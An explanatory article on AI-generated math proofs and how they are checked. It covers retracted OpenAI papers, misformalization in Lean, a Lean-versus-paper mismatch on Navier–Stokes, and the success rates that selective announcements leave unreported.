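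OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims and hypotheses. The company told reporters it had found the problems in an internal audit, while Scientific American credited outside experts.

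Errors are likely when a system attempts thousands of problems and no exact checker verifies the results. Suppose a model solves 350 of 4,000 problems and writes a wrong proof for each of the rest. If 1% of the wrong proofs pass review, the published collection contains about 37 of them, nearly a tenth of the total. OpenAI has not published an error rate for its own review, so the true share could be much lower or higher.

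Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he expects some of the proofs to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. He is concerned about those that have no Lean proof. Alex Townsend of Cornell thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, an independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted on the release has not endorsed the findings.

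OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company released the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science. It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, other mathematicians can't check the argument or exactly what it claims to prove.

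### Reading the statement instead of the proof

To check for misformalization, a person needs to read only the formal statement and the definitions it uses, not the proof. Ju and colleagues make this argument for Archon. Anderson's question takes a few lines to state, and Mathlib already defines rings, ideals and the other standard terms, so a specialist can review the statement much faster than they could read 19,000 lines of Lean.

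In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, which limits how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The disproof draws on class field theory, a large body of number theory for which nobody has found short proofs. In June Alexeev, who works at OpenAI, announced that he had guided ChatGPT to a complete Lean proof that assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms. Because the statement involves only points, distances and a rate of growth, a reader who knows no class field theory can still check what the Lean proof proves.

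Checking the statement is harder when Mathlib lacks the definitions it needs. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard cited the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which asserts that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. In November 2025 Mathlib contained elliptic curves but neither quantity. Anyone stating the conjecture in Lean would have to define both, and a reader would have to check those definitions and every new definition they depend on. The 11 faulty translations among the 50 *Annals* statements had already passed expert review, so one careful reading may not catch every error.

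Even when the formal statement has been read correctly, the check covers only the theorem, not a paper that accompanies it. One example is OpenAI's announcement on 8 September 2026 about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. A million-dollar prize problem asks whether their solutions always remain well behaved, and OpenAI claimed that they do not. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) repeats the company's claim that some 10,000 agents found a proof in 88 hours and a second model wrote the Lean version in another 17. It also reports finding no announcement by 20 September that outsiders had compiled the code, audited its axioms and confirmed that its theorems match the official problem.

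A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the code with the paper. Their study, *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), concludes that the Lean proof does not faithfully translate the written one. In one lemma and elsewhere, the Lean version places stronger conditions on the derivatives of certain functions. A lemma that assumes more is easier to prove, so the Lean version can be true even if the written version is false. Hansen still believes that the code contains a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, and OpenAI has suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

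The mismatch matters to mathematicians who want to learn from the written argument or reuse one of its lemmas. They would have to compare the two versions lemma by lemma, which would undo most of the saving in effort. It does not affect readers who only want to know whether the theorem is true, as long as the top-level statement is right.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs, claiming that there had been no progress on each problem's main result for at least a decade. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them.

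### Successes and unreported failures

A Lean proof of a well-checked statement is conclusive evidence that a system solved that problem once, so no control group or second trial is needed. But a list of solved problems can't show how often the system succeeds, how much each success costs when failed attempts are counted, or which kinds of problem it fails to solve.

OpenAI presented its August release, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, as a selection and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result. Willison (2026) noted that the company did not disclose how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If one attempt in 50 succeeded, each result would cost about $100,000 once failed attempts were included.

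Other reports also leave the success rate unclear. The Brief (2026) summarizes a paper from May by George Tsoukalas, Anton Kovsharov and colleagues, whose agent checks its proofs in Lean. The agent solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 conjectures from the OEIS, an online encyclopedia of number sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem. We can't calculate a success rate from either total without knowing how many problems the agent attempted. Ju and colleagues tested Archon on two of the ten problems in FirstProof, a set of research problems whose solutions were unpublished at the time. Archon solved both, but they were chosen partly because Mathlib already had the necessary definitions and theorems, so the results are weak evidence of how it would do on the other eight.

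OpenAI's October release is more informative because the company disclosed that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems. Dividing the 372 families by 4,000 gives a rough success rate of about 9%. The figure is imprecise because a family may answer several problems, some of the proofs may be wrong, and OpenAI published only results it considered significant enough. Sutherland wants the company to also publish the thousands of problems the model didn't solve, so mathematicians can see where it fails.

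Systematic trials on Erdős problems have found much lower success rates. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent that writes and checks proofs in ordinary language, on the roughly 700 problems then listed as open. Ju and colleagues credit it with four autonomous solutions, or about 0.6%. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven have documented successful and unsuccessful attempts by leading models on these problems. Tao put the true success rate at one or two percent, with the successes concentrated among the easiest problems. These figures describe older models and may be out of date, but they show that a full record of attempts can look very different from a series of announced successes.

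During the discussion of problem 124, Joseph Myers proposed a fuller test in which a developer would run a system on everything in Formal Conjectures on a fixed date, report every success, failure and misformalized statement, and repeat the test as systems improve. He warned that the collection is heavily biased toward areas where Mathlib has definitions, so even a complete report would not represent mathematics as a whole.

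Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has built a smaller test of this kind. Bloom chose 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and that he considered among the hardest and most interesting. A system must produce a complete Lean proof or disproof of each. Because the list was fixed in advance, unsolved problems count against a system instead of going unreported. Bloom estimates that AI systems had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this caliber.
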